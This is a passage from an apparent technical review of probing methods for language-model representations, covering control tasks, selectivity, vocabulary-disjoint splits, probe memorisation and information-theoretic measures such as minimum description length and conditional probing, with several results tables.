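| Telugu | 5,082 | 18.6 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 17.1 | −4.2 | 1.2 |
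| Urdu | 108,674 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

For tags, six of the eleven gains over fastText are negative, which would be impossible with perfect probes. A trained probe always leaves at least as much uncertainty as an ideal one, so each estimate of remaining uncertainty tends to be too high. If the excess is larger for BERT than for fastText, it can outweigh a small true gain. In Turkish, the estimate is 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText, so the BERT probe's excess must be at least 0.13 bits larger. This shows that the probe had trouble extracting tags from BERT's vectors with the data available, not that the vectors contain less information than the word type.

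The gains over one-hot vectors are positive everywhere, but they do not measure the effect of context alone. A one-hot vector gives a probe no useful information about a word missing from its training data, whereas BERT may provide clues from subwords that the word shares with familiar ones. The gain is largest in Tamil, at 31.4 per cent, where there are only 6,329 training tokens. Yet fastText, which also ignores the sentence, leaves less uncertainty in Tamil than BERT does. Much of the apparent benefit of context there must therefore come from better information about individual words.

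Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed for these broad tags lies in the word itself, and that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test of contextual representations. Dependency labels depend more on the sentence, and there BERT's gain over fastText is positive in all eleven languages, though never above 12.2 per cent. They also argue that with perfect probes the gain would equal the information that the sentence adds to the word type. It would be the same for any representation that preserves the sentence, so it would describe the language rather than BERT.

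Subtracting a baseline also causes a problem with the limited probes that researchers use in practice. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, consider a representation that encodes only the aspects of part of speech that the word does not determine. In the 100-token example, suppose a representation only marks the four tokens of "love" used as verbs, and 20 of the other 96 tokens are nouns. A probe trained on this representation would answer "verb" for the four marked tokens and "noun" for the rest, and score 24 per cent. Subtracting the memorising probe's 94 per cent gives −70 points, although the representation contains exactly the information that the memorising probe lacks.

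Conditional probing gives one probe both the baseline vector and the representation, then subtracts from its score that of a second probe, which receives the baseline vector with zeros in place of the representation. In the example, a probe given both the word and the signal gets 98 tokens right, so the result is +4 points.

Hewitt and colleagues re-examined ELMo's two layers with this method, using linear probes, with ELMo's own word vectors as the baseline. For 17 broad part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer's advantage halves once the probe can get the word from elsewhere. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that easier access to the word had favoured the first layer, although a small difference remains. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the word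 vector does not supply also lasts into deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggests.

Conditional probing accounts only for the information about the word itself that is available from the baseline vector. The contextual layers also contain information about neighbouring words, so some of the remaining 0.20 bits could come from memorised combinations such as "to love".

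## What happens when training and evaluation share no words?

In a type-disjoint split, no word type occurs in both the training and the evaluation data. A memorising probe therefore has no stored label for any word in the evaluation data and can only guess. Coverage *c* is zero, so the accuracy ceiling *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* falls to the chance rate *q*, which is 50 per cent with two equally likely labels.

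With real labels, too, a memorising probe can do no better than give every evaluation word the same label. Its score therefore cannot exceed the majority baseline, which is the share of evaluation tokens with the most common label. A probe that reliably beats this baseline must be using something besides stored labels for whole words.

A single split can mislead because a few common words can determine the score. If one word supplies 10 per cent of the evaluation tokens in a control task with *q* = 0.5, that word alone gives a guessing probe's accuracy a standard deviation of five percentage points. Averaging over several random splits of the vocabulary reduces this variation.

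### An earlier case: pairs of words

Memorised words had already been a problem in research on relations between words. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, studied classifiers that take fixed vectors for two words and decide whether the first implies the second, as "cat" implies "animal". A classifier that sees many positive training pairs with "animal" as the second word may learn to accept any such pair, whatever the first word is. They call this lexical memorisation.

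In a test of word memorisation, a classifier trained only on a one-hot vector for the second word of each pair had an F1 score of 0.96 on BLESS, the largest of five datasets. Adding information about the words' usual contexts did not improve the score. When the vocabulary was split at random into training words and test words, the best F1 score on BLESS fell to 0.67.

Levy and colleagues had to discard about half of the pairs in each dataset because those pairs combined a training word with a test word. This loss is expected, since two words assigned by coin toss land on opposite sides of the split half the time.

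*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) found that the validation set, which experimenters use to choose a classifier's settings, needs its own vocabulary too. The paper reports that tuning on familiar words favours settings that memorise, and these work less well on the new words in the test set. Choosing the size of a probe's hidden layer on familiar words could cause the same problem.

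A type-disjoint split does not block every shortcut. After the split, classifiers that received only the second word came within five points of the best F1 score on four of the five datasets. Classifiers also accepted mismatched pairs, such as "banana" and "animal", nearly as often as correct ones. Levy and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned which words tend to name categories, whatever the other word was. This works on new words, but it is not the relation between words that the researchers wanted the classifiers to learn.

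### Splitting the vocabulary of a translation model

In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) used a vocabulary split to study grammar in translation models. They trained LSTMs to translate French into Italian, German or English, then compared the models' fixed word vectors with the contextual representations from the last of three layers. Linear probes predicted the number and gender of nouns and adjectives, and the tense of verbs.

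They first ran a test much like a control task, a year before Hewitt and Liang coined the term. They gave a random half of the vocabulary a meaningless feature and trained probes to detect it from the fixed word vectors. When the training and test data shared words, a linear probe was 86 per cent accurate and a non-linear one 98 per cent. With a chance rate of 50 per cent, the ceiling formula implies from the non-linear probe's accuracy that coverage was at least about 96 per cent.

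For the real features, Bisazza and Tump split the 30,000-word vocabulary in half. They trained the probes on tokens of words from one half, tested them on tokens from the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. They left out words that were ambiguous for the feature being tested. For example, *gros* ("big") is ambiguous for number because its singular and plural look the same.

Probes on the fixed word vectors did no better than the majority baseline on any of the three features, even for frequent words, while probes on the contextual representations beat it on all three. If training and evaluation had shared words, the fixed vectors would probably have seemed to encode grammar too, because a linear probe could learn even arbitrary labels from them with 86 per cent accuracy.

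Probes predicted French gender most accurately from the model that translated into Italian, where nouns often have the same gender as in French, and least accurately from the model that translated into English. When Bisazza and Tump removed gender marking from the Italian text, accuracy fell sharply. All the models processed the same French sentences, so the differences must come from what each model learned to keep in its representations.

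### Comparing seen and unseen words fairly

Another way to detect memorisation is to split the sentences as usual, then compare a probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* argues that this comparison is uninformative because most seen words are frequent and most unseen words are rare. Rare words may be harder or easier to label for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

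The study makes the two groups comparable by choosing them in the same way:

1. Randomly divide the training sentences into halves A and B.
2. Train the probe on A only.
3. Apply it to the test sentences.
4. Count a word as seen if it occurs in A but not in B.
5. Count a word as unseen if it occurs in B but not in A.
6. Measure accuracy on each group and ignore all other words.

The only systematic difference between the two groups is whether the probe trained on their words, because swapping A and B would swap the groups. Coverage is 100 per cent for the seen group and zero for the unseen group. The gap in accuracy between the groups shows how much the probe gained from training on the words.

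The experiment probed a Czech-to-English translation model for broad parts of speech. The table gives averages over ten random divisions, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Input | Probe | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | Linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 24.1 |
| Fixed word vectors | Linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Fixed word vectors | MLP | 50 | 98.5 | 76.6 | 21.8 |
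| Fixed word vectors | MLP | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Contextual representations | Linear | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 3.3 |
| Contextual representations | Linear | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Contextual representations | MLP | 50 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 4.4 |
| Contextual representations | MLP | 30,000 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 |

Memorisation had the largest effect on fixed word vectors, where every token of a word gives the probe the same input. With 50 training sentences, the linear probe labelled nearly all seen words correctly but got a quarter of the unseen ones wrong. With 30,000 sentences, its accuracy rose by 14 points on unseen words and fell by 5 points on seen ones. It probably fell because the linear probe has limited capacity, since the larger MLP probe's accuracy on seen words hardly changed.

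The linear probe had zero gap on contextual representations, so storing labels gave it no advantage on these words, though it may still have been able to store them. The 3.3-point gap with 50 sentences is uncertain because accuracy on unseen words had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between repetitions.

The method mostly tests rare words, because common ones nearly always occur in both halves. Even a word found in five training sentences has only a 6 per cent chance of entering the comparison. The study defends this emphasis by arguing that general categories are most useful to a network for rare words, and that it may treat very common ones as special cases. The study accepts that the lack of moderately common nouns and verbs is a weakness.

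### Why regression controls score below zero

Wang and colleagues use both kinds of split in their study of two Pythia models. Their seven classification tasks, which include part-of-speech tagging, share word types between training and test data, so a control probe can score well by memorising words. Their five regression tasks are type-disjoint. Each asks a probe to predict a number, such as the logarithm of a token's frequency or of its probability after the preceding one or two tokens. For each of these tasks, they assign 80 per cent of the tokens, pairs or triples to training and the rest to testing.

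They score regression probes by R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those of always predicting the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the target, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the mean target. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

To see what a control probe should score, write the mean squared error as

Var(*y*) + Var(*ŷ*) − 2Cov(*y*, *ŷ*) + (mean of *y* − mean of *ŷ*)².

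Each test pair has a random target that is independent of everything the probe learned, so the covariance is zero on average. Wang and colleagues subtract the mean training target from all targets, which makes the last term small. Dividing the remaining error by Var(*y*) gives

R² ≈ 1 − (Var(*y*) + Var(*ŷ*)) / Var(*y*) = −Var(*ŷ*)/Var(*y*).

An R² of zero therefore corresponds to chance accuracy in classification. Any variation in a control probe's predictions makes its R² negative, so it can reach zero only by giving the same answer every time. In the experiments, control R² was negative throughout training on all five tasks.

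A probe can also have a negative R² on a real task if its predictions have the wrong mean. When Wang and colleagues centred the representations but not the targets, median R² on three of the real tasks fell to between −1.19 and −2.99, although the predictions were almost as strongly correlated with the targets as before. For token frequency, the mean target was −6.93, and the training run was too short for the probe's constant term to reach that value.

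Since selectivity is the real score minus the control score, a negative control score makes it larger than the real score:

selectivity ≈ real R² + Var(*ŷ*)/Var(*y*),

where *ŷ* is the control probe's prediction and *y* is its target. Suppose the control targets have a variance of 4 and the control predictions have a variance of 1. Control R² is then −0.25, and a real R² of 0.85 gives a selectivity of 1.10, although no probe can have an R² above 1. Wang and colleagues do find selectivity above 1 on some regression tasks.

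This also changes what selectivity measures. A control probe that fits its random training targets more closely tends to make more varied predictions on new inputs, which lowers its R² and raises selectivity. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, by contrast, better memorisation lowers selectivity. In type-disjoint regression, R² on the real targets is easier to interpret than selectivity, because a memorising probe cannot be expected to score above zero.

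The study mainly uses selectivity to find when a property becomes readable during the language model's training, and the problem has little effect on that use. The control scores hardly change during training, so subtracting them lowers the whole curve by about the same amount and barely changes when it rises most steeply.

Selectivity was negative on two classification tasks at every stage of training in both models. In one task, the probe predicts the direction and distance from each word to the word it depends on. In the other, it predicts the number of steps from a word to the top of the sentence's grammatical tree. The control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the representation, while the real labels depend on the sentence.

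Splitting the data so that training and evaluation shared no word types would have lowered the control score to chance and probably made selectivity positive, without any change in the model. The study's selectivity figures below 0 and above 1 therefore partly reflect how each task's data were split.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A split can put different word pairs in training and evaluation while letting the same words occur in both. For their pair tasks, Wang and colleagues keep only held-out pairs whose tokens both occur in the training data, which leaves 451 of 1,035 pairs. The probe has no stored value for these pairs, but it can use what it learned about each token.

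This helps because the log-probability of a token given the one before it is the sum of the token's log-frequency and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the preceding token changes the token's probability. A probe can predict the frequency part without knowing the preceding token. In Pythia-1B, the best R² was 0.82 for the full log-probability but 0.63 for the PMI alone.

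For triples, the log-probability of a token given the previous two is its log-probability given the previous one plus a PMI term for the earlier token. The probe predicted the sum with an R² of 0.76 but the PMI term with an R² of only 0.18, so most of what it could predict about triples evidently came from shorter combinations.

Their test of subject–verb agreement has a similar weakness. A probe reads the representation of the last token before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. No sequence of words before the verb occurs in both training and test data. Yet a lookup table that uses only the last token is right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. In every sentence, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". A singular noun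 just before the verb may therefore be a good sign that the verb is plural. The probe reached about 93 per cent, which is about 26 points better than always choosing the more common answer but only about eight points better than the lookup table.

### Shared subwords and lemmas

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) use a type-disjoint split instead of a control task. They ask why language models are bad at counting letters, such as the p's in "apple". For each letter, they train a linear probe to predict the count from the internal states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They take about 1,000 words from Wiktionary for each possible count and split the words 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets.

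They argue that a control task is unnecessary because a probe that memorised words would have no basis for labelling new ones. This is correct for whole words. A control probe would score at chance, which is 25 per cent if a letter's four possible counts are equally common. The real probes were more than 80 per cent accurate at most layers when they read the last subword of each word. The models' own answers were close to random guessing, so the probes could extract counts that the models failed to give.

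A probe can still memorise subwords under this split. Suppose a model divides "goodness" and "kindness" into two pieces each, the second being "ness". Both s's in each word are in "ness", so a probe trained on "goodness" could store the answer 2 for that piece and get "kindness" right. It can do this without having seen the combination of pieces in "kindness", contrary to Datta and colleagues' reply that memorisation is impossible because a new word is a new combination of subwords.

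The results for individual subwords provide better evidence, because memorised subwords cannot explain them. No subword occurred in both the training and the test data, but probes on the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B were still more than 90 per cent accurate.

Inflected forms can cause the same problem. "Apple" and "apples" are different word types, but they have the same number of p's. If a probe can recognise a word's lemma and has stored its label, the ceiling formula applies with coverage measured in lemmas. Suppose 60 per cent of evaluation words have a relative in the training data with the same label, and *q* = 0.25. A probe that memorises lemmas could then score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, even though no word form appears in both sets. The effect on letter counting should be smaller, because a sample of 1,000 words from a large dictionary will include few related pairs.

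How much a shared lemma helps depends on the property. In French, *pomme* ("apple") and *pommes* have the same gender but differ in number, so a label stored for the lemma would help with gender but not with number. A random division of the vocabulary puts one form in training and the other in evaluation half the time. Bisazza and Tump's probes on fixed word vectors still did no better than the baseline on gender, so they gained little from these related forms.

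Researchers can prevent this leak by grouping words by lemma before splitting them, which keeps related forms on the same side. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) probe the vectors that Pythia uses to score each possible next token, looking for broad categories such as words for animals. They train each probe on two thirds of the vectors and test it on the rest. Pythia's vocabulary has separate entries for the same word with and without a capital letter or a leading space, so a random split by entry would put some of these variants on opposite sides.

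A control task that gives each lemma one random label would reveal the leak, but an ordinary control task would not, because it labels "apple" and "apples" independently. A probe that scored above chance on new word forms in the lemma-level task would be using labels stored for their lemmas.

### Clues from neighbouring words

Contextual representations can carry information about a held-out word into the training data. Bisazza and Tump choose which tokens to train the probe on, but leave the sentences intact. In *la petite pomme* ("the little apple"), suppose *pomme* is a training word and *petite* a test word. The representation of *pomme* may contain traces of *petite*, and its training label is "feminine". The probe could learn to associate those traces with feminine gender, then label *petite* correctly at test time. This would work only if the model encodes a word in its neighbours'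 representations much as it does in the word's own.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* raises the possibility of such a leak. Its own method avoids the leak because the unseen words appear nowhere in the probe's training sentences.

Neither method prevents a probe from using neighbouring words that it saw in training. A probe can learn that a noun after *la* is feminine and apply this to a noun that was not in its training data. This is Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis. Bisazza and Tump's results on gender are compatible with it. Translating into English rarely requires a model to distinguish *la* from *le*, since both usually become "the", so its representations may preserve less of that distinction.

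Testing only unseen words whose neighbours are also unseen would remove the clue, but such words are rare. If 3 per cent of tokens are unseen and they are spread evenly through the text, a run of three unseen tokens starts at only about one position in 37,000.

### Words that cannot be held out

Function words such as "the" and "of" occur in so many sentences that researchers can hardly keep them out of a probe's training text. A set of sentences without them would not be representative of the language. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the vocabulary instead of the sentences, which lets them leave "the" in the text without using it as a training example.

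Some categories have too few words to split between training and evaluation. The Penn Treebank has a tag that applies only to the word "to". If "to" and its capitalised forms are held out, the tag never appears in training and the probe will get every "to" wrong, even if the representation identifies the word perfectly. Determiners and pronouns have more members, but a few very common words make up most of their tokens, so accuracy on these categories will depend heavily on which words are held out.

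Bisazza and Tump avoid this difficulty by probing only nouns, adjectives and verbs, classes that each contain thousands of words. Their results do not cover function words, which make up a large share of any text.

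## Does a probe's ability to memorise undermine its accuracy as evidence?

A probe that scores near the accuracy ceiling on random labels can evidently memorise words. The case for distrusting its score on real labels has three steps:

1. The probe scores near the ceiling on a control task, so it can store a label for almost every word type in its training data.
2. What the probe can do with random labels, it may also do with real ones.
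3. Its accuracy on the real task may therefore come from stored labels, which makes it weak evidence that the representation encodes linguistic structure.

Hewitt and Liang argue that the more decisions a probe can make without using linguistic properties of the representation, the less its accuracy has to reflect those properties. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had done.

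The first step is sound, because random labels follow no rule and a probe can beat chance on them only by storing them. But a low control score does not prove that the probe hasn't memorised real labels, since it may be too small to store random labels but large enough to store real ones. A probe that has learned that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs only needs to store exceptions such as "family" and "supply", whereas in a control task it has to store the label of every word.

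### From "can memorise" to "does memorise"

The second step is the weakest. It shows only that the probe may be memorising, and there is reason to think it often does something else, because real tags have regularities. If nouns and verbs lie in different regions of the vector space, one boundary between them correctly classifies thousands of word types, while a stored label helps with only one. Training will tend to find the boundary first because it removes more errors.

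When Hewitt and Liang narrowed their MLP-1 probe, its control accuracy fell greatly but its accuracy on real tags hardly changed, so tagging did not need the lost capacity. The wide probe may still have used that capacity for tagging, but a researcher concerned about this can report the narrow probe's score instead, and the conclusion about the representation will barely change.

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* objects that control tasks alter the data by using random labels, on which a probe may behave differently than on real ones. The study therefore kept the real labels and compared the probe's performance on rare words it had trained on with its performance on similar words it had not. This comparison directly tests whether probes rely on stored labels, but it provides little evidence about common words, which make up most of a text.

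Subtracting a probe's control accuracy from its real accuracy assumes that because the probe can memorise, it did. Li and Subramani subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP probe's, and take a negative result to mean that the MLP probe's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. Suppose both probes label 95 per cent of real examples correctly, while the MLP probe scores 80 per cent on the control task and the linear probe 60. Their selectivities are 15 and 35 points, so the result is −20, even if the two probes give identical answers on every real example. This shows that the MLP probe is better at memorising, but not that it memorised anything in the real task.

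### Is memorising words a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks themselves. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. They argue that removing this ambiguity and assigning labels at random may produce a fairly trivial task that does not look like natural language.

A defender can reply that the control task does not need to resemble language. It measures only the ability to memorise, and because the task is artificial, nothing else can produce a high score. The objection is stronger against selectivity, which subtracts accuracy on the control task, where each word always has the same label, from accuracy on the real task, where a word's label can vary. A probe that memorises words scores several points lower on the Treebank's real tags than on the control task, so selectivity partly measures how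 ambiguous English words are.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation at all. Knowing a language involves memorising thousands of words as well as knowing general rules, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

The best reply is that the memory belongs to the probe. A language model that has learned that "senator" is a noun has knowledge of English, whereas a probe can store "noun" for "senator" from its training labels, and that knowledge came from the people who labelled the text. Selectivity does not separate the two cleanly, though. If a model keeps the identity of each word easy to read, the control task becomes easier and the model's selectivity falls, even though keeping track of words is surely part of processing language.

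### Learning the task or finding the structure

Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information I(*T*; *R*), which is how much knowing the representation *R* reduces uncertainty about the tag *T*. A probe's average error in bits, its cross-entropy, is

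cross-entropy = H(*T* | *R*) + KL,

where H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that *R* really leaves, and KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so a probe can underestimate the information in *R* but cannot overestimate it, provided there is enough evaluation data.

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the uncertainty about a tag is 3.61 bits without the representation, and their best BERT probe reduces it to 0.23 bits. The representation therefore provides at least 3.38 bits. A simpler probe that left 0.50 bits would show only that it provides at least 3.11. Both bounds would be correct, but the more accurate probe's is closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex it is.

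This follows from their definition, but the definition leaves out Hewitt and Liang's concern. If a vector identifies the word "senator", and "senator" is always a noun, the vector contains full information about the tag, whether or not the language model groups "senator" with other nouns. Mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a model that has a category of nouns from one whose vectors only identify individual words.

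Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rewriting the same equation:

cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL.

A probe's error can be low because I(*T*; *R*) is high, meaning that the representation is informative, or because KL is low, which they interpret as the probe having learned the task. The algebra is right, but the interpretation is doubtful. A probe with a KL of zero extracts exactly what the representation contains, which is what Pimentel and colleagues want from a probe. Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a probe might add distinctions of its own, and this probe has not done so.

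### The dispute over plural names

The two sides also disagree about singular names such as "Dataproducts", which Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes often tagged as plural proper nouns (NNPS). The MLP probes were slightly more accurate than the linear ones overall, mainly because they more often distinguished adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment". But Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probes tagged the names by combining separate clues, and so represented the model's information less faithfully.

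Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that because the more complex probe makes fewer errors in total, researchers who use the simpler one will misinterpret the representation more often.

At 97.3 per cent accuracy against 97.2, the MLP probe gets only about 40 more words right out of some 40,000. More importantly, a wrong tag is not always a misreading of the representation. If a model does not mark some distinction, a faithful probe ought to get it wrong. Hewitt and Liang did not test their explanation, so the errors do not settle which probe is more faithful. The errors do not come from memorisation either, because a probe that had stored the correct tag for "Dataproducts" would have used it. They suggest that a probe can work out a rule of its own, an ability that a control task does not measure.

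Pimentel and colleagues give a similar answer to another of Hewitt and Liang's examples. An MLP probe tags words no better from ELMo's second layer than from an untrained network, while a linear probe does slightly better from the second layer. They say this shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo, and by their own theorem accessibility is the only thing that could differ.

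### Why every representation holds the same information

According to the theorem, the contextual vectors of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its tags as the sentence itself. This assumes that no two tokens in different sentences or positions ever have the same vector. Each sentence then has its own sequence of vectors, so some function can recover the sentence from them. Processing data can never add information about a tag. Since the vectors are computed from the sentence and the sentence can be recovered from the vectors, neither can contain more information about the tags than the other.

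Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar property for GPT-style models and also tested it by comparing the final vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs. They found no two the same in any model or layer. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for counting two vectors as identical.

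In a GPT-style model, a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, whereas in BERT it depends on the whole sentence. The GPT-style vector for "back" in "the senators back the bill" therefore contains no information about "the bill", and the theorem applies to "the senators back".

The theorem does not depend on training. A network with random weights also gives different sentences different vectors, so it holds as much information about grammar as a trained one. If probing is supposed to measure the amount of information, the answer is known in advance, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that looking for syntax in contextual vectors is then nonsensical. Nikolaou and colleagues make the related, more constructive point that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

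Yet probes do score differently on different layers and networks, so the information must be easier to extract from some than from others. Pimentel and colleagues accept that other researchers may have meant ease of extraction, and they urge the field to define it properly. Counting a probe's layers is not enough to define it, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

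On this view, memorising is a form of extraction that takes more capacity and more labelled examples than applying a general rule, because the probe has to store a label for each word. The original argument then becomes a question of how much the training labels had to supply.

### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to compress them. A label the probe gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to send, and a label it gives a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits. The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total, called the description length, also includes the bits needed to convey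 the probe.

They calculate the description length in two ways. One uses a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights, with less precision for weights that matter less. Training minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the weights and the labels, and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save on the labels.

In the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, so no weights need to be sent, and the sender uses the probe to compress the next block. They repeat this process, retraining on everything sent so far and roughly doubling the data each time. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code.

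Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data, control task and MLP-2 probe. The table gives test accuracy and description length in kilobits. Without compression, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo representation | Accuracy: tags | Accuracy: control | Variational: tags | Variational: control | Online: tags | Online: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
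| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits as the real tags. The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. Training began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, but 272 and 260 for control labels. This is good evidence that tagging from ELMo does not require the probe to memorise a long list of words. However, ordinary training does not penalise size, so it may not find this small solution.

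Description length also depends less than accuracy on the experimenter's choices. Across ten probes with hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, the variational code for real tags on the model's first layer stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits, while accuracy on the control task ranged from 82.0 to 92.7 per cent. Changing the random seed could change which of the two contextual layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter description length.

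Control accuracy was higher than tagging accuracy for the word vectors in eight of the ten settings. Voita and Titov say this means accuracy gives the wrong result, but we should expect it from vectors that contain no context. Such a vector is enough to determine a word's random label, but not the real tag of a word like "back", which depends on context.

It is also unsurprising that control labels always take more bits, because description length has a minimum on a control task, much as accuracy has a ceiling. If the text has *V* word types and each random label has an entropy of *H* bits, no code can average fewer than *V* × *H* bits, because the labels are independent and each has to be sent at least once. With perhaps 40,000 types and 4.2 bits per label, the minimum for any probe or representation is about 165 kilobits, nearly twice what the real tags take on the first layer.

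Comparing representations on the real tags is more informative. Words are easier to identify from the word vectors than from the first layer, yet encoding the tags takes 163 kilobits from the word vectors and only 85 from the first layer. The saving must come from something other than the word's own identity, though not necessarily from grammar that the model has learned. In a separate experiment on a larger corpus, encoding the tags took 483 kilobits from the word vectors, 209 from ELMo's first layer, and 273 from a network with random weights above the same word vectors. The random network achieved about three quarters of the trained network's saving, or about three fifths by the online code, so much of the saving evidently comes from mixing in the neighbouring words.

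ELMo's second layer is better when judged by selectivity, but the first is better when judged by description length. The first layer may still benefit from how easily the probe can read the word, because description length does not correct for this.

### Giving both probes the word

Conditional probing removes this advantage because both probes that Hewitt and colleagues compare receive the word vector. Both can memorise which tag goes with which word, so that ability should largely cancel out. This addresses the worry about memorised words more directly than selectivity does, because both probes are trained on the real labels.

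The method comes with a definition of ease of extraction, based on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The researcher first chooses a family 𝒱 of functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label *Y* is then the lowest error that any member of the family can achieve:

H_𝒱(*Y* | *R*) = min over *f* in 𝒱 of the average of −log *f*(*Y* | *R*).

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the probe receives *R*. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' theorem applies. With a restricted family, processing can create usable information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original text, but only a reader who can break the code can use it. They reject the conclusion that probing is meaningless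 and say that its goal is not to estimate mutual information.

In ELMo, conditional probing halved the first layer's lead over the second for part of speech but changed it less for other properties. The lead fell from 0.18 bits to 0.13 for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, and stayed at 0.01 for named entities, such as people and places. Easy access to the word therefore distorted the comparison of layers mainly for part of speech, the property that depends most on the word itself.

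The result still depends on the chosen family. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, and decline to say which family is correct. Unlike the online code, their method does not measure how many examples a probe needs, but they note that researchers could combine the two.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues' control functions simplify the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the choice between them hardly matters, because the errors of the two methods differ only by irrelevant terms if researchers measure both in cross-entropy. Belinkov repeats in a survey that the two are almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

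The proof assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. This is true on average over many random draws of the labels, but a probe trains on one draw, in which the word determines the label and the representation usually reveals the word. If the labels and the representation were independent, no probe could beat chance on a control task, yet Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes came close to the ceiling. Without the assumption, the terms dropped from the proof as irrelevant include how well the probe memorises, which control tasks are meant to measure.

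The experiments give little support either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them once by selectivity and once by Pimentel and colleagues' gain. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because changing the measure from accuracy to cross-entropy within one method gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But those correlations are low too, which suggests that all these rankings are unstable.

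### How researchers use selectivity now

Selectivity remains a standard check. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves the question open. The survey is right to be cautious about low selectivity, but its claim about high selectivity is too strong, because a small training set also raises selectivity by lowering the ceiling. It also describes control labels as random labels for inputs, without saying that all tokens of a word type must have the same label.

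Control tasks are meant to catch probes that memorise words and still do well on held-out data because the same words occur there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies the idea to a simpler problem. It trained 1,272 probes, of which 591 fitted their training data well. On new data, 165 of these put the right answer among their top ten at least half the time, while 426 did so less than a tenth of the time. The paper calls this exactly the asymmetry that control tasks were designed to detect, but ordinary held-out examples were enough to expose these 426 probes.

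Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it was less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Excess Separability* (2026) adapts the idea to a new use, probing for signs that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe has to separate two sets of items, so it might succeed by using any superficial difference between them. The study therefore requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from the surface differences alone.

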